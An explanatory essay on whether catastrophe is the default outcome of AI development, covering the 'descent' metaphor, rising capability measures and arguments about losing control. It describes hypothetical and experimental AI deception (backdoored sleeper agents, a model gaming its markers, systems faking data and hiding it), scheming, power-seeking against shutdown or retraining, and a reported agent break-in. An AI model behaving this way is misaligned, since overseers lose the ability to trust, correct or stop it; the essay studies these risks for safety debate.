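# AI development as a dangerous descent with uncertain brakes, and whether catastrophe is the default outcome

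## The descent picture and what "default outcome" means

The descent picture compares artificial intelligence (AI) development to a vehicle going down a dangerous slope with brakes that may not work. It has no single author. Researchers, company executives and campaigners have used versions of it since at least 2024, mostly to argue that AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, that competition pushes their developers to keep going, and that nobody has shown that the means of steering and stopping will work when needed. Some of them conclude that catastrophe is the default outcome of AI development, while others reject that conclusion.

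Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. Catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity, so a cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month would not count. The worry is that a badly aligned superintelligence leads to loss of control, and loss of control to catastrophe. Neither step is automatic; for example, people could lose control of a weak system and suffer little from it.

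### The parts of the picture

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, told a Montreal conference in 2024 that developing AI was like driving a winding mountain road in fog. He said the fog might hide a precipice, and science could not yet settle whether it did (Lowey, *AI development is like speeding in a car*, 2024). In his version, rivalry between companies and, increasingly, between countries pushed developers onward.

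*A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, which Bengio (2025) published in TIME the following spring, adds passengers to the picture. The reader sits in the car with loved ones, on a new road without signposts or guardrails, while others focused on the economic rewards at the destination urge everyone to press the gas pedal. Bengio's remedy is "headlights and guardrails", his image for a research programme he calls Scientist AI. The programme aims to build a system that explains and predicts honestly but does not act like the autonomous agents that companies are building. It could check what those agents propose to do and block anything too risky. Bengio told Goldman (2026) of Fortune that by January 2026 this work had shifted his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". That is a researcher's opinion of his own project, so it is modest evidence that the approach will work.

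Brakes are absent from Bengio's article but central to the work of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes on this subject in his own name. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he names three "security factors", abilities that a civilisation needs in order to build advanced AI without losing control of it. Together with the slope and the push, these factors make up the descent picture as follows.

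| Part of the picture | What it stands for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The slope | Rising AI capability | Each new model does more, with less help |
| The push from behind | Competition | Rival companies, rival countries |
| The steering | Safety progress: the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely | Shaping an AI system's motives, limiting what it can reach, hardening the outside world against it |
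| The view ahead | Risk evaluation: the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of AI development involves | Tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, structured safety arguments |
| The brakes | Capability restraint: the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it | Caution by one developer, limits on computing power, agreements with checks, enforcement by governments |

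A simplified model shows how the three factors work together. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a "safety range", the most powerful AI it can build or deploy safely. Danger begins when the frontier passes the safety range. Suppose a developer can safely handle systems up to level 10 on an invented scale, has built up to level 8, and plans to build a level 12 system next. Safety progress could extend the range to 12, and capability restraint could delay the project until that happens. But neither helps much if the developer's tests wrongly rate the planned system at level 9, because the developer would then go ahead, believing the system was safe.

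On this model, a developer can safely move quickly as long as its safety range grows faster than its frontier. If its safety research has stalled, almost any pace is dangerous.

Steering corresponds only loosely to safety progress. Carlsmith's own analogy is a dark cave with patches of toxic slime that release poison gas when touched. Risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, restraint is the ability to stand still, and safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime. Melting the slime removes the hazard, which steering around it would not do. Carlsmith also counts some steering as capability restraint, since a government or company can turn developers away from the riskier kinds of AI without stopping work on the rest.

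In a 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith distinguishes "building the brakes" on AI development from using them. Building them means gaining the option to slow or stop if stronger evidence of danger arrives. Someone who thinks a halt today would be a mistake can still support that.

Campaigners for an immediate stop reply that waiting makes a halt harder, because AI companies grow richer, society comes to depend on their products, and more chips and data centres come into use. But in an essay on using AI labour for safety work, Carlsmith notes that early attempts at restraint might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have practice in coordinating and some of the machinery in place. He is also sceptical of plans to race to the brink and brake at the last possible second. Whether the brakes weaken or improve depends a good deal on what people do while they wait, so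 we can't settle the question from the descent picture alone.

### Where the picture misleads

Unlike a car, AI development has many drivers. In Carlsmith's model, each developer has its own frontier and safety range, so one careful developer does not make the others careful. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). The heads of rivals OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind voiced support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But governments did not follow, and AI development did not obviously slow. President Trump refused, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

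Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, offered a better image of this in TIME in 2023. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but if the ice breaks, they all fall in. One person reasons that he should sprint first, because Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful.

This image has no slope, and nobody in it moves without deciding to. Grace was arguing against comparing AI to an arms race. The side that gets ahead in an arms race can win, but in AI the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is a losing move even for a selfish player. Carlsmith likens some versions of the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) later makes the same argument using rival cities, each hauling a wooden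 horse through its own gates before its enemies can. Both images leave out momentum, which is what the descent picture conveys best.

It can be hard to judge how much momentum AI development has. Bengio's car is driving up the mountain, so it would slow if the driver lifted a foot from the pedal, whereas a car going downhill would speed up. AI development at present looks more like the climb, since it depends on money, chips and skilled work that people choose to supply. The case for the descent picture rests on what Carlsmith calls the AI capabilities feedback loop, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. That loop would make progress accelerate from within, though people would still have to provide the computers and leave them running.

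Amodei's own writing shows how much such judgements can change. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in April 2025, he called the technology's progress inexorable and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Seventeen months later he was asking the industry to slow down, citing early signs of AI improving itself and a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI resembles rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. He still opposes a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", a claim that Lifland (2026) disputes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed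 by an international deal. The two disagree about how much to slow down, but neither regards the descent as inevitable.

A slope also suggests that capability is a single line with superintelligence at the bottom. Carlsmith uses a single line in his model but calls capability "extremely multi-dimensional" and says the aim is to stay out of the unsafe regions of a large space. A system that predicts how proteins fold may be superhuman at that task but unable to plan or act in the world. There may therefore be side routes that avoid the descent, and Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to be one. Anthony Aguirre, whose proposal Carlsmith discusses, would give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and build powerful tools instead. Carlsmith expects such routes to sacrifice more usefulness than their supporters hope, but he thinks they are worth exploring.

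The descent picture puts nothing good at the bottom of the hill, so continuing looks foolish and stopping appears to sacrifice nothing. Most of the writers who worry about the danger also want AI's benefits. Bengio hopes for faster science and new treatments. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He runs a company that sells AI, but others also expect large medical benefits. The picture therefore leaves out a choice that Carlsmith describes between two ways of avoiding loss of control. "Victory" keeps the main benefits of superintelligence, and "costly non-failure" gives up some of them. He would accept the second if necessary.

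### Three meanings of "default"

Writers mean at least three different things when they call catastrophe the "default" outcome of AI development, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A no-effort default is what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. A present-course default is what happens if things continue as they are, including the effort people are already making and can be expected to make. A planning default is what decision-makers should assume until someone shows otherwise, so it sets the burden of proof rather than predicting an outcome.

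Tomato plants left without water through a hot August will die, which is the no-effort default. If a neighbour has promised to water them every evening and usually keeps her promises, they will probably live on the present course. An owner who has not yet heard back from the neighbour might still plan as if nobody were coming.

Carlsmith supplies a way to state the difference more exactly. He separates the "problem profile", the technical facts about how hard alignment is, from the "competence profile", the range of problems that a civilisation would manage to survive. The facts are uncertain but outside anyone's control. The response is partly a matter of choice. The overall chance of failure adds up over all the possible problem profiles:

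P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure given that profile)

Effort changes only the second factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Without special effort, people fail 90% of the time if it is hard and 30% if it is easy, so the overall chance of failure is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. With the effort already expected, those rates fall to 40% and 2%, and the overall chance falls to 21%. Failure is then more likely than not on the no-effort reading and fairly unlikely on the present-course reading, even though the odds that alignment is hard are the same in both.

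Published claims about doom usually carry a condition, which people tend to leave out when they repeat the claim. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments worldwide change course. That makes extinction the default on the present course only for someone who expects governments not to change it. *The Problem*, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for extreme danger, also gives a conditional warning, since one of its key points is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

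Holden Karnofsky's "default picture", on his blog Cold Takes, falls somewhere between a no-effort default and a present-course default. He proposes asking where the ship is pointed now instead of where it will end up, so the picture includes current safety efforts but leaves out corrections that people may make later. Karnofsky treats it as a starting point, and would then ask how it might be wrong if other possibilities play out. In a footnote about plans to "save the world" with a single decisive act, Carlsmith objects that such plans are often based on the assumption that doom is the default outcome, which he does not take for granted.

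Disputes over the planning default are about who has to prove what. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts treating the risk as zero until someone demonstrates it with treating the technology as risky until someone demonstrates that it is safe. In an online discussion, Krueger places the onus on developers to make the case for safety. Carlsmith would make it illegal under national law for a company to proceed with development that could endanger everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. Regulators already treat aircraft in roughly this way, and they can ground an uncertified aircraft without believing that it will crash. People can likewise accept such a rule for AI without believing that catastrophe is likely. Carlsmith also warns against requiring formal proof or near-total consensus, since pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers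 continue while everyone waits.

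## How fast capability is rising, and why speed matters for safety

In Carlsmith's model, the danger depends on how fast capability rises compared with safety work. Suppose that the longest task AI can complete doubles in length every four months, that each doubling brings new hazards, and that researchers need twelve months to deal with one doubling's hazards before starting on the next. After a year, the task length has doubled three times and researchers have dealt with the hazards of one doubling, so they are two doublings behind. After three years they are six behind, and the newest systems can complete tasks 64 times as long as the longest that researchers know how to make safe.

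More staff would help, because several teams could work on successive doublings at once. If work on each doubling started the day it arrived, researchers would end up three doublings behind and stay there as long as the doubling time held at four months. If it fell to two months, the same programme would leave them six doublings behind.

In practice, the length of a safety programme can change, since AI may speed up safety research too and companies can move people onto it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on the company's own use of AI, reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. This figure measures effort but doesn't show how much sooner the work will be finished.

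Governments also need time to understand the problem and pass laws, and hiring researchers does little to shorten that time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios' *First look* that one reason to delay superintelligence to 2040 is to give society more time to prepare.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of the pace is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

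As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate the human time for each task, then fit a curve that predicts each model's chance of success. In the notation that METR (2026) used in a March note on its methods, the curve amounts to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours if β is 1 and 30 minutes if β is 0.5. A model can therefore have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable on short tasks.

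Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, traces the rise through the company's own Claude models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that task length has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. That raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to eightfold.

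Some of the early growth may be due to how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Anthropic's models moved through that easier range in the first of the two years.

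METR's time horizon trend has proved more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong as well.

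METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on five of those. When a model passes most of the long tasks, few failures remain for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR could therefore say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

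METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the results. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, was not surprised. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but choosing a research direction is hard to train this way.

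### When AI speeds up AI research

The trend could steepen through Carlsmith's feedback loop, as AI takes on more of the research. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round of the loop would also leave less time to check a model before it helps build its successor. In the full version of the loop, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its successor by itself. Anthropic wrote in June that this had not happened and was "not inevitable".

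By August, according to Anthropic's own figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. This measures how much work people have delegated, not how much faster the models are improving as a result.

Researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

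Much of the public evidence is a chart of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The rise in Anthropic's score sped up from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. Analysts use a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the rule holds for Anthropic's version, the doubling time fell from four months to about two, the same change that doubled the shortfall in the example above.

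METR's estimate of the speed-up in the chart ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that allowing for this leaves a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on evidence other than the chart. But Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

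In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers must be working if the overall pace of progress has doubled. She works at METR but did not contribute to the report or see the unredacted version. She treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, which get more out of each unit of compute and so can partly make up for limits on chips. If the two had contributed equally and only software sped up, the pace of software progress would have to triple. Compute would still contribute half of the old overall pace, so software's contribution would have to rise from half of that pace to one and a half times it.

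Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so software progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. She allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure seems to fit Cotra's estimate, but it comes from interviews and informal polls. In May, METR (2026) had dismissed an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge such gains.

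How much of the acceleration is due to AI is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and the extra compute then explains part of the gain. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times as much labour. If compute rises in step with labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. On this account, the loop depends on both better AI and more chips, so a shortage of money or chips could slow it.

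METR's researchers looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress and found none likely to do so in the next 12 months, but their view changed several times as they got new information. If the speed-up keeps compounding, a company that now makes two years of progress in one year could later make the same progress in six months, then in three. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" of this kind reaches superintelligence within a year. She is extending a trend from about a year of data, much of it hidden, and nobody has yet observed the later speed-ups.

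Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning line at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August the company reported a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the line. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed the line.

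### What agents do on real research work

OpenAI's figures suggest a weaker loop. The company found only a small increase in its models' rate of improvement on a metric similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI also estimated how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. The horizons in the table are rough calculations that apply METR's curve to those success rates, using typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

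| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% values are less reliable because they assume the curve holds for tasks much shorter than any in the table.

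Naam reaches a similar result from more detailed data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and at about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold success rates down.

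Even so, people have to check the work of an agent that fails one time in five on a 15-minute task, which limits how far the loop can run without them. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. OpenAI concluded that humans "remain a core part of the AI research loop".

### Forecasts and the time left to react

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

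Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change, so his group's forecast and Cotra's extrapolation are not independent of each other. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved and that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. Lifland's median then moved three years in three months, so it could easily move again.

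Others who worry about the same risks are more cautious about timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones found that most people in AI safety expect the extreme dangers to be years away, not months.

Sceptics of a runaway loop doubt that money and compute will keep growing as they have, or that better AI research alone would produce exponential danger. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that people wrongly treat all use of AI to improve AI as alarming. He calls the ordinary kind "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input to its own production. He distinguishes this from giving AI control over its successors, which he opposes.

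If the 2027 forecasts are right, a twelve-month safety programme begun at the end of 2026 would finish around the time the superhuman researcher arrived, or later. Governments and companies would have to rely mostly on tests, laws and agreements that already exist or are nearly ready. If the slow view is right, they have years to test safeguards and correct mistakes, and drastic measures taken now could give up benefits for little gain in safety. But slower progress helps only if people use the time. In the example at the start of this section, safety work would just keep up if the doubling time were twelve months, but would fall behind again if the programme slipped to eighteen months.

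## Why developers might lose control of advanced AI, and why they might not

Rapid progress in AI is dangerous mainly if advanced systems are hard to control. *The Problem*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published online in February 2025, gives the best-known argument that they are. Developers train an AI system instead of writing its aims, and MIRI expects training to produce aims that nobody intended. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would have reason to gather power and resist correction. If it succeeded, everyone would die, and developers could not correct the mistake.

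Each step depends on the one before. For example, if developers can reliably train AI to have the aims they want, it matters much less what a superintelligence with the wrong aims would do.

### What training changes and what it leaves hidden

A modern AI model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a measure of error, run the model on examples, and calculate for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. They then nudge every weight in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is how fast the error rises as w rises, and η sets the size of the nudge. Developers repeat this process, called gradient descent, many times.

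The finished model does well on the measure, but engineers usually cannot explain from its weights how it does so or why it made a particular choice. Researchers have made some progress in working out what happens inside models. But *The Problem* reports that in 2024 Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, called it "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude that they had the problem under control.

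Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope see the same method as a reason for optimism. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which Byrnes (2023) discusses in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, puts the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%. A parent can only reward or punish a child, whereas a developer can calculate how to change every weight in a model to make a behavior less likely. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, Belrose and Pope argue, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the plan and reuse its circuitry for something more useful.

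Nate Soares of MIRI objects in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a model's weights is far from understanding them. He also expects researchers who come to understand models to find ways to make them more capable before they find ways to align them. Pope replies that Soares missed the point, because gradient descent works even when nobody understands the model.

Pope is right about that, but gradient descent responds only to what affects the measured error. If a hidden plan never changes the model's answers during training, removing it reduces the error only if the freed circuitry can do something more useful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. A commenter on his essay asks why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire. People and models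 learn differently enough that the comparison is weak evidence either way.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper of January 2024 provides some direct evidence that hidden behavior can survive testing. Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them secret when people tested it. It also reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie to the testers. But Anthropic gave the model these instructions deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce hidden behavior.

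### Why training might reward deception

A model that people reward for good answers might learn to be honest, or it might learn to tell them what they want to hear. Its answers look the same either way until those people are mistaken about something.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra uses this difference to argue that AI could take over. She imagines a model called Alex that plans creatively and understands its own situation, including that people are training it. Suppose Alex answers 1,000 questions, and the person marking them has mistaken beliefs about 50. If Alex always tells the truth, it scores 950. If it gives whatever answer the marker believes, it scores 1,000, so training pushes it towards deceiving the marker.

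Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Alex would knowingly go against what people intended whenever that raised its reward, and if human control weakened, it would have reason to take control itself. Cotra assumes that companies take basic steps to make their models behave safely, but she argues that several of the most obvious safety measures would fail to prevent the problem.

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky imagines such a failure at a company whose AI research systems fake data to make their new algorithms look better. The company finds out and trains them not to. Known incidents become rare, and a manager takes this as proof of safety, but the systems have mostly learned to avoid getting caught. MIRI likewise warns that training a model against suspicious thoughts can drive them "underground".

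Better marking would reduce the incentive to deceive. If a second checker corrected 40 of the marker's 50 mistakes, an honest Alex would score 990, and deception would add only ten points. But checking becomes harder when the AI works on problems that people do not fully understand. A person can spot a false statement about the capital of Peru more easily than a flaw in the design of a new kind of computer chip.

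Training might also fail to find the highest-scoring strategy. A model could learn honest habits early and keep them because the few extra points from dishonesty were too weak an incentive to change them. Cotra replies in the appendices to her essay that anyone who argues this is claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent falls short. She would want to see researchers correctly predict this kind of shortfall many times before relying on such a claim.

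### Counting possible aims

MIRI also argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. It compares this to a lottery in which most tickets lose. Philosophers and AI researchers call this a counting argument, meaning one that treats an outcome as likely because there are more ways for it to happen.

Carlsmith sets out a counting argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to score well, whereas an honest model needs fairly specific goals to get the same score. In this sense there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

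In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) show that the same reasoning gives a false answer in another case. They use an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions get all 992 examples right. Nearly all of those functions get nearly every other problem wrong. If counting were a reliable guide, the network should have memorised its examples and failed at everything else, but networks trained this way do generalise to new problems.

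Tom Goldstein and colleagues created networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on anything else. They did this by rewarding the networks for doing poorly on new examples. Ordinary training somehow avoids such networks, so it does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should treat them all as equally likely. But the probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *counting arguments in ai safety*, an essay posted online, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

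| How to pick the line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Choose both end points at random | 1/3 |
| Choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

Nobody can say which answer is right without knowing how the line was drawn. The essay's author thinks that counting arguments give some evidence about AI but cannot justify confidence. In the discussion below the essay, the author adds that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. For AI, the question is what kind of selection would make "don't kill us" as common a trait as legs, and nobody knows how hard that is to arrange.

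Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and wrote that it would be "super good news" if the arguments for scheming all turned out to be bogus, but he did not think Belrose and Pope had shown this. He argued that before anyone had tested neural networks, it would have been reasonable to see a substantial chance that they would memorise examples and fail on new ones. Experiments, not philosophy, ruled that out, and there are no comparable experiments on systems much smarter than people.

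### When the situation changes

The addition network was given new problems of the same kind as its old ones, but a trained program can do worse when the situation changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right-hand end anyway. Putting the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

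MIRI expects something similar to happen with superintelligence on a much larger scale. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people came to like sweet and fatty food, which used to be a good guide to nutrition, and later invented junk food. Soares gives birth control as another example, and argues that someone who watched squirrels breed successfully would learn little about whether smarter squirrels would invent it.

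Pope considers the comparison with evolution almost worthless, because the details that explain what happened to humans have no counterpart in machine learning. For example, evolution cannot directly adjust a brain's connections to correct a behavior, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a model. He and Belrose also think that a model can easily learn human values and base its decisions on them. If so, AI would become aligned well before it could destroy civilization.

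Soares is sure that an advanced AI would know what people want, but he doubts that it would care. In his example, an AI trained to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann might reason as von Neumann would have, notice that it was not human, and conclude that it had no particular reason to help the people using it. Pope says this misreads his claim, which is about what the AI would base its decisions on, not just what it would know.

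The coin experiment suggests that both sides have a point. The program learned the wrong lesson, but the researchers largely corrected it with a modest change to its training: they moved the coin. Developers cannot correct a superintelligence the same way, because they would have to repeatedly give it a real opportunity to take over the world.

### From the wrong aim to seeking power

Stockfish, a chess program, captures pieces and restricts its opponent's moves because doing so helps it win, not because it dislikes its opponent. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with almost any ambitious goal would treat people the same way. It could achieve more of its goal if it kept running, kept that goal, and controlled more resources, so anyone trying to switch it off or retrain it would be an obstacle.

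MIRI also expects a superintelligence to win any conflict. It imagines, at a minimum, something like a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. In one week they would do about 200 years of thinking. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, since thinking faster doesn't make chemicals react faster. But it expects them to find ways to need fewer tests.

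A superintelligence might have reason to keep people around if trading with them were useful. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone less able. MIRI replies that the gains from trade have to exceed the gains from taking over. People once relied on horses for transport but did not keep the surplus horses in work after cars arrived.

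The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the power-seeking argument in *Artificial Intelligence* and present it as holding under certain assumptions. The kind of goal a system has matters a great deal. Stockfish is far better at chess than any human, yet it does nothing to stop its owner from closing the program, because it considers only moves on the board. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that developers can use AI systems without long-term goals of the kind that would justify taking over. Such a system could have some strange motives and still be safe. Carlsmith is less worried than MIRI, especially about systems of intermediate ability.

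Belrose and Pope go further and question whether an objective inside an AI system would act like a person's ambition. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program, trained on past cases, rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That would be a serious failure, but the program would not blackmail the hospital's managers to cancel surgery, because such a plan would not score especially well with a program trained on ordinary medical cases.

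These are good reasons to think developers can build powerful AI that does not seek power, but weaker reasons to think everyone will. MIRI argues that long, difficult tasks require a system that keeps pursuing its objective when plans go wrong, which makes such systems valuable. Byrnes expects somebody to build AI with strong ambitions of its own even if a safer method is available. Some people will want a project done whatever the consequences, others will trust safeguards that don't work, and a few will do it just to see what happens.

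Byrnes also warns that the case for easy control relies on future AI being trained much like today's language models. He expects the most powerful systems to resemble brains more closely and to keep learning as they work. Developers can currently return a model to exactly the same state after each test, but a system that kept learning would soon differ from the one they had tested.

### Whether a few years with near-human AI would help

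MIRI's fear that there will be no second try depends partly on how quickly AI passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. *The Problem* considers a long pause at human level unlikely. It notes that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. It claims that once AI can do something at all, it does it far better than any person, either immediately or very soon afterwards.

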